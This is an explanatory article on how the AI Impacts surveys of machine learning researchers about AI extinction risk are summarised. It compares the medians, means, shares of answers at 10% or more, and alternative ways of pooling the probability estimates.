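# Medians, means and the high-estimate minority in surveys of machine learning researchers on extinction risk

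## The surveys and the questions they asked

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed people who publish in machine learning four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, about how fast they expect AI to advance and how they expect it to affect humanity. It calls the series the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Most of the questions concern timing, such as when a machine will be able to fold laundry or do a surgeon's job. A few ask for the probability that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something about as bad, and the answers to those made the headlines.

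In October 2023, 1,321 researchers answered one of these questions. The median (middle) answer was 5%, the mean (average) was 16.2%, and 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. A journalist could therefore use the same answers to report accurately that AI researchers put the risk at 5%, that they put it at 16%, or that about half of them put it at 10% or higher.

Published accounts variously quote the survey's median, its mean, or the share of respondents who gave an estimate of 10% or more. AI Impacts released the results in January 2024 as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines that month were all variations on "a 5 percent chance artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity", which is the median. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes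 a mean of 14.4% within 100 years and lists it above individual estimates that range from under 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports the share of respondents at 10% or more as 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question, and calls this "a non-negligible proportion", although the top of the range is more than half. Only *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question with an audience at Harvard, gives the median and the mean together.

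### Whom AI Impacts invited

For the 2016 and 2022 waves of ESPAI, AI Impacts contacted people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes how the team listed the researchers who had published at either conference in 2021, randomly assigned half of them to a separate survey, and contacted about 4,271 people in the remaining half whose email addresses it could find. It received 738 responses, some partial, between June 12 and August 3.

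The 2023 wave was nearly four times as large. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), collected the names of everyone who had published at any of the six venues in 2022, and found addresses for 20,066 of them. In a pilot with two random groups of about a thousand people each, the paid group answered at a substantially higher rate than the unpaid group, so the team offered all participants $50 or an equivalent. In total, 2,778 people answered at least one question before the survey closed on October 24. The response rate was 15%, down from 17% the year before.

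Widening the pool could have changed the answers by itself. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked for this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (October 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, which covers both waves. They found that the 58% of 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions very similar to those of the full sample. Public attention to AI also reached a turning point between the two waves, with the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI.

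### How the questions ran

No participant saw the whole questionnaire. To cover many topics in about a quarter of an hour, AI Impacts sends most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so each question usually gets far fewer answers than the survey has participants. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, by Katja Grace, who has led all four waves, reports that in 2023 an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The figure responds to readers who took the small numbers as a sign that respondents had skipped questions or dropped out. Because questions are assigned at random, the people who answer one question should resemble those who answer the others, apart from sampling error.

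Nearly all respondents in 2023 were asked about extinction twice, first in a general question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). ESPAI defines HLMI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition concerns what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and excludes tasks such as jury service, for which being human is itself the qualification. Respondents had to suppose that HLMI "will at some point exist" and divide 100% among five outcomes for its overall effect on humanity "in the long run". The best outcome was "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Between them were "on balance good", "on balance bad" and a roughly neutral outcome. This is the only question of its kind that goes back to 2016.

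The label "extremely bad" leaves a good deal to the reader, and in 2022 AI Impacts added more direct questions to find out what respondents meant by it. All of them concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", an extinction-level outcome for short, and all of them ask for a single probability in the respondent's own figures. They differ in the cause or the period:

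- The any-cause question (question 1 in the paper) asks about "future AI advances" in general, with no date attached.
- The loss-of-control question (question 2) asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The 100-year question (question 3), which AI Impacts added in 2023, repeats the any-cause question with the words "within the next 100 years".

Each person received one of the three. In 2023 about half got the any-cause question and about a quarter got each of the others.

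The general question and the direct ones differ slightly in what they cover. The general question assumes that HLMI will exist, so respondents must set aside any doubt that it will. The any-cause question doesn't assume this, so respondents have to account for the chance that AI never gets that far. It also covers harm from AI systems well short of HLMI. However, the general question's worst category is more loosely defined, and might include a lasting global tyranny or some other disaster that a respondent would not call extinction or disempowerment.

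Even the direct questions covered more than whether AI would "wipe out humanity," as the headlines put it. AI Impacts chose the wording to include futures that amount to the end of humanity without the death of every person. Grace acknowledges that, as a result, nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 5% or 20% stands for literal extinction and how much for disempowerment. Some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments.

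### What the respondents answered

The table shows the results by wave, taken from AI Impacts' summaries and the two versions of the paper. For the general question, the figures refer to the probability respondents gave to the "extremely bad" outcome. A dash means that these publications contain no comparable figure.

| Question | Wave | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
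| General (HLMI "extremely bad") | 2016 | – | 5% | 9% | – |
| General (HLMI "extremely bad") | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| General (HLMI "extremely bad") | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Any cause (question 1) | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| Any cause (question 1) | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control (question 2) | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
| Loss of control (question 2) | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
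| Within 100 years (question 3) | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The last column includes everyone who answered 10% or higher. One passage in Grace and colleagues has the wording "a greater than 10% chance", but the abstract and the chart of the shares both use 10% or higher. The distinction matters more than it would at most cut-offs because 10% is a round number and a popular answer. The respondents at 10% or above form the high-estimate minority, although they were a narrow majority on the loss-of-control question. Across the three direct questions from 2023, about 47% of the 2,637 answers were 10% or more. That percentage is calculated from the published shares, and ESPAI does not report it.

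The medians in this table hardly change. The general question has had a median of 5% in every published wave, although the field changed greatly over that period, and the direct questions had the same medians in 2023 as in 2022. The means of the direct questions also stayed within about a point, though the 2022 figures are rough because they rest on only 149 and 162 answers. The mean of the general question rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022 and returned to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents answering 10% or more fell by ten percentage points from 2022 to 2023. That fall may not mean that researchers grew less worried, since the direct questions show no such decline and the 2022 mean is unusually high compared with 2016 as well. AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of the questions between 2022 and 2023, which may have had some effect.

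The answers about loss of control are also inconsistent with the answers to the general question. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could bring about an extinction-level outcome, since people could also use it deliberately to that end. Such an outcome therefore can't be more probable through loss of control than through AI in general, yet the median was 10% for the loss-of-control question and 5% for the general one. When this pattern first appeared in 2022, AI Impacts suggested that it might be noise, because different people answered the two questions, or might come from the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge a specific, vivid story more likely than the general category it belongs to. The larger 2023 samples make noise a less plausible explanation. The medians were in the same order again, and the means differed by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of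 the difference (calculated here from the published standard deviations and sample sizes). Adding a few words about control therefore seems to have raised the answers.

The general question had the lowest mean in 2023 even though its description of disaster was the loosest, which suggests that the answer format also affects the estimates.

Grace and colleagues report that 68% of participants in the 2023 survey thought good outcomes of HLMI more likely than bad ones. The mean probabilities add up to 52% for the two good outcomes and 27% for the two bad ones (again an addition of published figures). Of those net optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 64% of all participants gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. A researcher may easily expect AI to turn out well and still give extinction a one-in-ten chance. In the 2022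 survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%.

The 2024 wave is missing from the table because AI Impacts does not appear to have published its results. The AI Impacts FAQ listed them as "coming soon!" in October 2025 and still did in June 2026. The FAQ mentions a few incidents from the 2024 fieldwork but gives no probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, cites the 2022 and 2023 waves and nothing later from the series. The newest ESPAI figures on extinction therefore date from October 2023.

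### The field and the risk-focused community

ESPAI invites researchers who publish at the leading machine learning and AI venues, whether or not they are interested in catastrophic risk. Most of them work on other subjects. The invitation describes the survey's topic only as the future of AI progress.

The risk-focused community is a much smaller group of people who work professionally on AI safety or existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally irreversible collapse of humanity's prospects), or who attend that community's invitation-only meetings. Its members tend to give far higher probabilities than the field's median. The two groups overlap, since an AI safety researcher with a paper at NeurIPS belongs to both, and ESPAI counts their answers like anyone else's.

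People compare the two because the result bears on whether outsiders should take the community's warnings seriously. Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that she had often met the assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. She grants that this would be a strong reason for the public to feel reassured if it were true, but she thinks the survey disproves it. Grace and colleagues likewise conclude that the concern is "widely held within the AI research community" and not confined to a few experts. A sceptic can point to the median of 5% in the same table, which is well below what the community's members typically say.

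AI Impacts is not a neutral party. It has ties to the AI safety community, as Grace says herself, and two funders of work on existential risk, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The team has published its questions and the anonymised answers, so others can check the figures and summarise them differently.

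## What the median, the mean and the share above 10% each show

The three headline figures for the any-cause question in October 2023 (5%, 16.2% and 47%) are far apart because they measure different features of the same 1,321 answers.

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. With 1,321 answers, it is the 661st, so at least half of the respondents gave that figure or lower, and at least half gave that figure or higher. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by 1,321. The third figure, a tail share, is the fraction of respondents whose answer was at or above a cut-off, in this case 10%.

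An invented example shows how each figure can change with little or no change in the others. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%. Their median is 5%, their mean is 16.2%, and 40% of them answer 10% or more, which is close to the real results. If the highest answer is 95% instead of 65%, the mean rises to 22.2% and the other two figures stay the same. If the 10% answer is 9% instead, the share at 10% or more halves to 20%, while the mean falls by only 0.2 points and the median doesn't change. If the 5% answer is 9% instead, the median rises to 9%, the mean rises by 0.8 points, and the share at 10% or more stays the same.

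The median is the figure to quote for what a typical researcher thinks, but it doesn't show how far the other estimates are from it. The mean does depend on those distances. It is the probability a person would hold, on average, if they adopted the estimate of a respondent picked at random. Forecasters who use the mean as a group prediction call it a linear pool, and it is one of several ways to combine forecasts.

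The share of answers at or above a given level shows how many researchers think the risk is at least that high. With a 10% threshold, answers of 10% and 90% count the same, and the share depends heavily on the threshold chosen. On the general question in 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 58% of respondents put the risk at 5% or more, 38% at 10% or more, and one in ten at 25% or more. Depending on which level counts as substantial, a writer could truthfully report that most researchers, over a third or a tenth see a substantial risk.

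Felton (2024) reported two medians as means in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, an article published on the science news site IFLScience within days of the preprint. The article said that the "mean prediction put the odds at 5 percent" and that the 100-year question had produced the same mean. The actual means were 16.2% and 14.4%, about three times the medians.

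The median of 5% is an estimate of the risk, though it is easily mistaken for the share of researchers who are worried. At least half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more, because at least half of any group is at or above its median.

The mean can be mistaken for a typical answer. On the any-cause question the mean was 16.2%, but 53% of respondents answered below 10%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* sets the mean from the 100-year question beside the estimates of named individuals, though 59% of respondents to that question answered below 10%.

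Showing every answer avoids having to choose between the median, the mean and the share above 10%. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, did this for the general question in the 2022 survey because the median of 5% did not show the whole distribution. She drew one column for each respondent and ordered the columns by the probability each person gave the worst outcome.

### Why the mean is above the median

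Because probabilities run from 0% to 100%, when the median is 5%, an answer can be at most 5 points below it but up to 95 points above it. If one respondent answers 100%, it takes 19 answers of 0% to bring the average of those 20 answers down to 5%.

A median of 5% gives very little information about the upper half of the sample, and it is compatible with a mean anywhere from about 2.5% to about 52.5%. The mean is 2.5% if half of the respondents say 0% and the rest say 5%, and 52.5% if half say 5% and the rest say 100%.

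The mean also exceeds the median for any other quantity whose lowest possible value is close to the typical answer. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked experts for the year by which advanced AI would have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Müller and Bostrom explained that nobody could name a year far earlier than the median, because those years had already passed, while the form allowed any year up to 5000.

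A low median produces a gap between the median and the mean only if respondents also disagree. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the any-cause question to 241 large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Their median was 10.0% and their mean 10.2%. The middle 90% of the models gave figures between 3.5% and 15.8%, so there were few high answers to pull the mean upward. The gap can also vanish when answers centre on the middle of the scale, because there is as much room below the median as above it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience's median answer before the event fell in the band from 40% to 60% and the mean was 50.5%.

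ESPAI's general question allows the same comparison within one group of people, because each of the 2,704 respondents in 2023 divided 100% among five outcomes. The medians and means come from AI Impacts, while the last column and the totals are calculated here.

| Overall effect of HLMI | Median | Mean | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 23% | 13 |
| On balance good | 25% | 29% | 4 |
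| More or less neutral | 20% | 21% | 1 |
| On balance bad | 15% | 18% | 3 |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 9% | 4 |
| Total | 75% | 100% | – |

The gap between the mean and the median is largest for an extremely good outcome. The median probability was 10%, but enough respondents gave a very high probability to raise the mean to 23%. A mean far above the median appears wherever most people give an outcome a low probability and some give it a high one, whether the outcome is good or bad.

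Means and medians also differ in their totals. Each respondent's probabilities for the five outcomes add up to 100%, so the five means do too. The five medians add up to only 75%, because a different person may be in the middle for each outcome. The medians do not form a consistent forecast, since they leave 25% of the probability unassigned.

### How high the upper tail goes

The publications don't give the average answer of the high-estimate minority, the respondents at 10% or more. The published figures do narrow it down. For the any-cause question the steps are as follows (this is a calculation made here, and ESPAI does not report the result):

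1. Of all respondents, 47% answered 10% or more, so 53% answered less than 10%.
2. The median is 5%, so at least half of all respondents answered 5% or less. That leaves at most 3% of them between 5% and 10%.
3. The lower group adds the most to the mean if half of all respondents said exactly 5% and another 3% said almost 10%. The contribution is then 0.50 × 5 + 0.03 × 10 = 2.8 points. It adds the least, 0 points, if everyone in the group said 0%.
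4. The whole mean is 16.2 points, so the upper 47% must supply between 13.4 points (16.2 minus 2.8) and 16.2 points.
5. Dividing by 0.47 gives the average answer in the upper group, which is between about 28.5% and 34.5%.

Researchers in the high-estimate minority therefore gave an average estimate of around 30%, and together their estimates account for at least four-fifths of the mean. The phrase "at least a 10% chance" is accurate but could easily suggest that their estimates cluster just above 10%.

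The preprint by Grace and colleagues also gives the interquartile range for each direct question, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the answers. For the 100-year question, the range is 19.9 points and the median is 5%. The 25th percentile must be between 0% and the median, so the 75th must be between about 20% and 25%. By the same reasoning, the 75th percentile is between 19% and 24% for the any-cause question, whose range is 19 points, and between 29% and 39% for the loss-of-control question, whose range is 29 points and whose median is 10%. Because people prefer round numbers, the most likely values are 20%, 20% and 30%. So roughly a quarter of the respondents put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 20% or higher, even within 100 years.

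Kauk, who compared the anonymised answers with those of the language models, reports that answers to the any-cause question ranged from 0% to 100%, and that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. One respondent in twenty therefore answered 70% or more. The next table combines these published figures. The ranges in its last column are calculated for this report and show the least and the most that each group could add to the mean of 16.2%.

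| Respondents to the any-cause question, from lowest to highest | Their answers | Points added to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 50% | 0% to 5% | 0 to 2.5 |
| Next 3% | 5% to just under 10% | 0.15 to 0.3 |
| Next 22% | 10% to about 19–24% | 2.2 to 5.3 |
| Next 20% | about 19–24% to 70% | 3.8 to 10.4 |
| Highest 5% | 70% to 100% | 3.5 to 5 |

Most of the gap between the median of 5% and the mean of 16.2% comes from the hundreds of people who gave figures such as 10%, 20%, 30% or 50%. The highest 5% of answers supply between a fifth and a third of the mean, but without them it would still be between 11.8% and 13.4%, more than twice the median.

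### Round numbers and a median that stays at 5%

Most people who estimate a probability choose a round number, so their answers bunch on a few values. Statisticians call this heaping. It explains why the median in ESPAI has been either 5% or 10% for every extinction question in every published wave, even though respondents typed in their own figures and could have written 4% or 7%.

On the general question in 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5% and 37.8% gave at least 10%, so a fifth gave at least 5% but less than 10%. Answers below 5% end at about the 42nd percentile and the median is 5%, so everyone between the 42nd and 50th percentiles must have answered exactly 5%. The median would have been the same if any other respondent in that range had been the middle one (again a calculation from the published shares).

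In its FAQ, AI Impacts responded to readers who had suggested that unworried researchers gave up on the survey partway through, making the results look too gloomy. As a worst case, Grace supposed that the least concerned 5% of participants never reached the end, and that the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the direct extinction question. The true medians would then be the answers now at the 47.5th percentile for one set of questions and the 45th for the other (she pooled the three direct questions), and both of those answers are still 5%.

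This is good evidence that a modest number of missing optimists did not create the headline figure. It also shows a weakness of the median. If the median stays the same when a twentieth of the sample is removed, it will also stay the same when a twentieth of the respondents change their minds.

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean answer to the general question fell by five percentage points and the share of respondents answering 10% or more fell by ten, while the median stayed at 5%. The drop in the share is more than four times its standard error (calculated here from the shares and sample sizes), so chance does not easily explain it.

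The published shares show how the median could stay at 5%. In 2022, 52% of respondents answered below 10%, and at least 50% answered 5% or less. The middle respondent was therefore at the very top of the group that answered 5%. If two or three more people in every hundred had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled to 10%. By 2023, the share answering below 10% had grown to 62%, and the middle respondent was well inside the group at 5%. The median therefore stayed the same even though a large part of the sample had shifted downward.

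The high-estimate minority also gave lower estimates in 2023 than in 2022. The same method as before puts its average answer to the general question between about 23% and 29% in 2022, and between about 14% and 21% in 2023. The median alone shows neither this drop nor the fall in the share of respondents who answered 10% or more.

Heaping can exaggerate a difference between medians as easily as it can hide one. In 2023 the median for the loss-of-control question was 10%, twice the 5% median for the any-cause question, but the mean was only about a fifth higher and the share of answers at 10% or more was only four percentage points higher. That difference in share was just enough to move the median from the heap of answers at 5% to the heap at 10%.

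None of the three summaries distinguishes well between small risks and negligible ones, though the difference is enormous to a researcher who thinks the danger is a fantasy. Grace remarks in the FAQ that many answers of 0% or 1% might stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and that correcting them would not change the median and would hardly change the mean. For example, if three in ten respondents had written 1% but meant one in a million, the correction would lower the mean by 0.3 percentage points and leave the share above 10% unchanged.

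### "At least 10%" and "greater than 10%"

The stray wording "greater than 10%" in the paper by Grace and colleagues also reached the public, because Felton quoted it. The results of the loss-of-control question show that this wording is wrong. Of the question's 661 respondents, 51.4%, or about 340 people, are counted in this share. If all 340 had answered more than 10%, the median, which is the 331st answer from the top, would also have been more than 10%. The reported median is exactly 10%, so the 51.4% must include people who answered exactly 10%, and the correct wording is "at least 10%". The same presumably applies to the 47% and the 41%, since the paper's chart labels all the shares alike.

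The paper does not report how many respondents answered exactly 10%, so it is unclear how much the stricter wording would lower these shares. If, for illustration, one respondent in ten had given that answer, the share above 10% on the any-cause question would be 37%, or "over a third" rather than "nearly half".

### Whether "heavy-tailed" is the right word

A distribution with a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2% and answers up to 100% can be called "heavy-tailed" only in a loose sense. In probability theory, a distribution is heavy-tailed if, as values increase without limit, the chance of exceeding them shrinks more slowly than it would under any exponential curve. Standard models of large fortunes have this property. No distribution of probabilities can have it, because probabilities cannot exceed 100%.

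The mean of the ESPAI answers is stable because no single answer can change it much. A respondent who switches from 0% to 100% moves the mean of 1,321 answers by less than 0.08 points. In heavy-tailed data, by contrast, a single case can dominate the mean. One billionaire in a sample of a thousand people may own more than all the others together, and mean wealth is then a poor guide to what anyone else owns. The standard deviation of the ESPAI answers is 23 points, which gives the mean a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a second random sample of the same size would probably have a mean within a point or so of 16.2%.

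In everyday use, "heavy-tailed" may just mean that surprisingly many answers are far above the typical one. A benchmark for this looser sense is an exponential distribution, in which answers thin out at a constant rate from 0% upward. The comparison here is calculated from the published figures. An exponential distribution with a mean of 16.2% would have a median of about 11% and a standard deviation of 16 points, with about 1.3% of its values at 70% or higher. The real answers are more crowded near zero, with a median of 5%, but also more spread out, with a standard deviation of 23 points. About 5% of them are at 70% or higher, nearly four times the share in the exponential distribution.

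The answers are strongly skewed, with a long upper tail, but this skew depends on measuring distance in percentage points. An answer of 70% is 65 points above the median of 5%, while an answer of 0.05% is less than 5 points below it. Measured by ratio, the low answer is much further from the median, because 70% is 14 times the median and 0.05% is a hundredth of it.

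## Which way of combining answers suits which question

An average can also measure distance by ratio instead of in percentage points. Many forecasters combine probabilities this way, and on answers as scattered as ESPAI's the result can be a third of the ordinary mean. Ten invented answers, with roughly the shape of the real ones, are few enough to work through by hand:

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 75%

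The panel's median is 5% and its mean is 15.9%. All figures for the panel are calculated from invented numbers, not taken from a survey.

### Trimmed and geometric means

A trimmed mean leaves out the k lowest and the k highest of n answers and averages the rest. If p₁ is the lowest answer and pₙ the highest, the formula is:

trimmed mean = (pₖ₊₁ + … + pₙ₋ₖ) ÷ (n − 2k)

Dropping the panel's 0% and 75% answers leaves eight answers with a mean of 10.5%. Dropping two answers at each end gives 7.2%, dropping three gives 5.5%, and dropping four leaves only the two middle answers, whose mean is the median. The analyst's choice of how many answers to drop therefore determines how close the result comes to the median. Dropping the same number at each end still lowers the mean here, because the 75% was 59 points above the full panel's mean and the 0% was only 16 points below it.

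A geometric mean multiplies the answers instead of adding them, and takes the nth root of the product:

geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A single 0% makes the whole product zero, so the analyst has to replace it with a small number. If the 0% is replaced with 0.1%, the panel's geometric mean is 4.4%. The method can also give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. The geometric mean of the chances that the disaster does not happen (99.9%, 99%, 99% and so on down to 25%) is 78.9%, which brings the total to 83.3%.

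The geometric mean of odds avoids this. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The method takes the geometric mean of everyone's odds, called g here, and turns it back into a probability:

g = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n)

pooled probability = g ÷ (1 + g)

For the panel, g is 0.056 and the pooled probability is 5.3%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same figure, so some writers call the method averaging log odds. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, call the general version logarithmic pooling and describe it as an average of the experts' evidence. They say this and the linear pool, or plain mean, are by far the two most studied methods.

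| Aggregate | Result for the panel |
|---|---|
| Mean (linear pool) | 15.9% |
| Trimmed mean, one answer cut at each end | 10.5% |
| Median | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds, 0% read as 0.1% | 5.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds, 0% read as 0.0001% | 2.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds, 0% left as it is | 0% |

The last three rows differ only in the value the analyst substitutes for one person's 0%. Each time that value is made ten times smaller, the panel's pooled odds fall by about a fifth. In the 2022 ESPAI, a quarter of respondents gave 0% for an extremely bad outcome, so the same change would cut the pooled odds by 44%. Dropping the highest and lowest answers before taking the geometric mean of odds removes the panel's only zero and gives 5.4%, but removing a quarter of a sample would require a very heavy trim.

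In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) ran into the same problem when he reanalysed ESPAI's forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones, because many respondents had answered exactly 0% or 100%. He tried winsorising, which means replacing every answer beyond some limit with the limit itself, but rejected it for headline results as "a highly subjective choice that massively affects the results". On the timeline data, the ordinary mean roughly equalled the geometric mean of odds winsorised at 10% and 90%, which shows how little the ordinary mean responds to extreme answers. The two are also close for the invented panel, where the winsorised geometric mean of odds is 16.7% and the ordinary mean is 15.9%.

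### The argument for the linear pool

People who use the mean as a forecast often have an argument like this in mind:

1. One of the respondents has the right probability, and the other answers add nothing to it.
2. Nobody knows which respondent that is.
3. Each respondent is equally likely to be the one.

The rest follows from the law of total probability. There is a one-in-ten chance that the right figure is 0%, a two-in-ten chance that it is 1%, and so on up to a one-in-ten chance that it is 75%, which gives 15.9% overall. Mennen (2021), in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, states the first premise more exactly. The good expert has taken all available information into account and is well calibrated, so things this expert calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Mennen also requires that the reader still have no idea who the good expert is after seeing the answers.

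A reply to Mennen shows how that condition can fail. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The average is about one in 100, which would make a lottery ticket an excellent buy. Here the tenth person's answer is enough to show that they are wrong. Another reader responded with a case that has the same numbers, but in which the tenth person is better informed. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine of them work out how rarely a sequence of that length would occur by chance, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. A reader cannot tell the two cases apart from the figures alone. For extinction from AI, a reader who is sure that an answer of 75% is like the one in ten for the lottery has already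 taken a side in the dispute that the survey was supposed to inform.

The third premise, equal weights, matters a great deal when a few people's answers account for most of the mean. Halving the weight of the panel members at 20%, 40% and 75% lowers the mean to 10.8%, and doubling it raises the mean to 22.6%. Forecasting research gives some support to equal weights as a default. The 2017 paper *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* quotes the finding that simple averages "seem to work as well as or better than fancier combining methods". Better weights usually come from a forecaster's record on earlier questions, but nobody has a record on human extinction, so weighting ESPAI respondents equally reflects ignorance about which of them are better at forecasting it.

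Careless answers are a problem for both the first and third premises, since someone who typed a number without thinking is very unlikely to be the good expert. The answer most often suspected of being careless is 50%, which some people may write to mean that they have no idea. If the panel member at 40% was guessing and would have said 5% on reflection, correcting that answer lowers the mean from 15.9% to 12.4%. A careless 0% distorts the mean far less, since correcting the panel's 0% to 5% raises it by only half a percentage point.

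The argument also fails when respondents hold different pieces of evidence, because several of them may each be partly right. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Two experts each see the coin land heads once, and each correctly estimates a two-thirds chance of heads on the next flip. If they saw the same flip, the right combined estimate is also two-thirds. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, and the right combined estimate is three-quarters, higher than either expert's own.

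Mennen accepts this exception and shows that the correction can go in either direction. If two experts start at 50% and each move to 25% on separate evidence, their combined estimate should be 10%. If they start at 10% and each move up to 25%, it should be 50%. Two researchers who both answer 5%, the ESPAI median, on separate evidence would have a combined estimate of about 21% if they started from 1%, and about 1% if they started from 20%. AI researchers have read many of the same papers and heard the same arguments, so their evidence must overlap heavily and the true correction would be much smaller. But there is no agreed starting probability for extinction from AI, and without one even the direction of the correction is unknown.

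Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best possible combination of them, assuming every forecaster is calibrated on the evidence they hold. In Mennen's model only one forecaster is calibrated, and the mean is then exactly right. So the choice of method depends on whether the researchers who disagree about extinction each know something relevant or most of them are wrong.

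### The argument for the median

The median suits a reader who is mainly worried about bad data. If less than half of the answers are typing errors, jokes or wild guesses, they cannot push the median outside the range of the careful answers, however extreme they are and even if nobody can tell which they are. If the panel member who answered 75% had meant to type 7.5%, the correct mean would be 9.2%, but the median would still be 5%.

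The ESPAI results would survive a fair amount of this. Imagine that one respondent in ten wrote 50% to the any-cause question without meaning it. Leaving those people out would cut the mean from 16.2% to about 12.4%. The median of the remaining nine-tenths would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, and AI Impacts has found that this is still 5% when the three direct questions are pooled. (The one in ten is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic.)

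The same resistance becomes a fault when the high answers are sincere. If 51 of 100 people say 5% and 49 say 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 47%. The median would still be 5% if the 49 had said 6%. If two of the 51 switched to 90%, the median would jump to 90%, while the mean would rise by less than two points. Nobody acting on that group's advice would want to treat it as agreed on 5% before the switch and on 90% afterwards.

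Defending the median as a forecast therefore requires believing that much of the upper half of the answers is noise. ESPAI's answers are less divided than those in this example, but roughly a quarter of respondents put the risk at 20% or more, and ignoring how high their estimates were is a substantial judgement about them. Using a trimmed mean requires a weaker assumption of the same kind, because it discards only the answers beyond the cutoff.

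### The argument for the geometric mean of odds

Critics of the linear pool usually object that it barely responds to changes in small probabilities. In Adamczewski's example, one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, so their mean is 5.5%. If the lower forecaster says 0.1% instead, the mean only falls to 5.05%, although that person now thinks the event is ten times less likely. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. If the lower forecaster has good reasons for such a small number, the geometric mean of odds keeps information that the linear pool mostly discards.

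The geometric mean of odds also handles new evidence consistently. If the panel learns something that is three times as likely to be observed in a world headed for disaster as in a safe one, then by Bayes' rule everyone should triple their odds of disaster. The geometric mean of odds moves from 5.3% to 14.5% whether the analyst pools the answers before or after this update. The linear pool gives 36.2% if the analyst pools first, but 26.3% if the members update first. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, lists this inconsistency, which Norman Dalkey pointed out in 1975, among the main objections to linear pooling.

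A supporter of the mean can reasonably reply that the evidence favoured the panel members who had thought disaster likely, so they deserve more weight afterwards. If the analyst scales each member's weight by the probability that member had given to the evidence, the second route also leads to 36.2%. On this view, the linear pool looks inconsistent only because the analyst left the weights unchanged, and the geometric mean of odds looks consistent because its weights don't adjust to show which members forecast better.

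The geometric mean of odds can give inconsistent probabilities when a question has more than two possible answers. In Mennen's example, exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The method assigns 32.5% to every event, for a total of 97.5% instead of 100%. Scaling the figures up to 100% fixes the total, but then the probability of the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two. Pettigrew describes a related result that Kevin McConway and Carl Wagner proved in the early 1980s. Suppose the pooled probability of an event may depend only on what people say about that event, and must equal their answer when they all agree. Linear pooling is then the only method that always keeps the probabilities consistent. This matters for ESPAI's general question, where respondents divide 100% among five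 outcomes.

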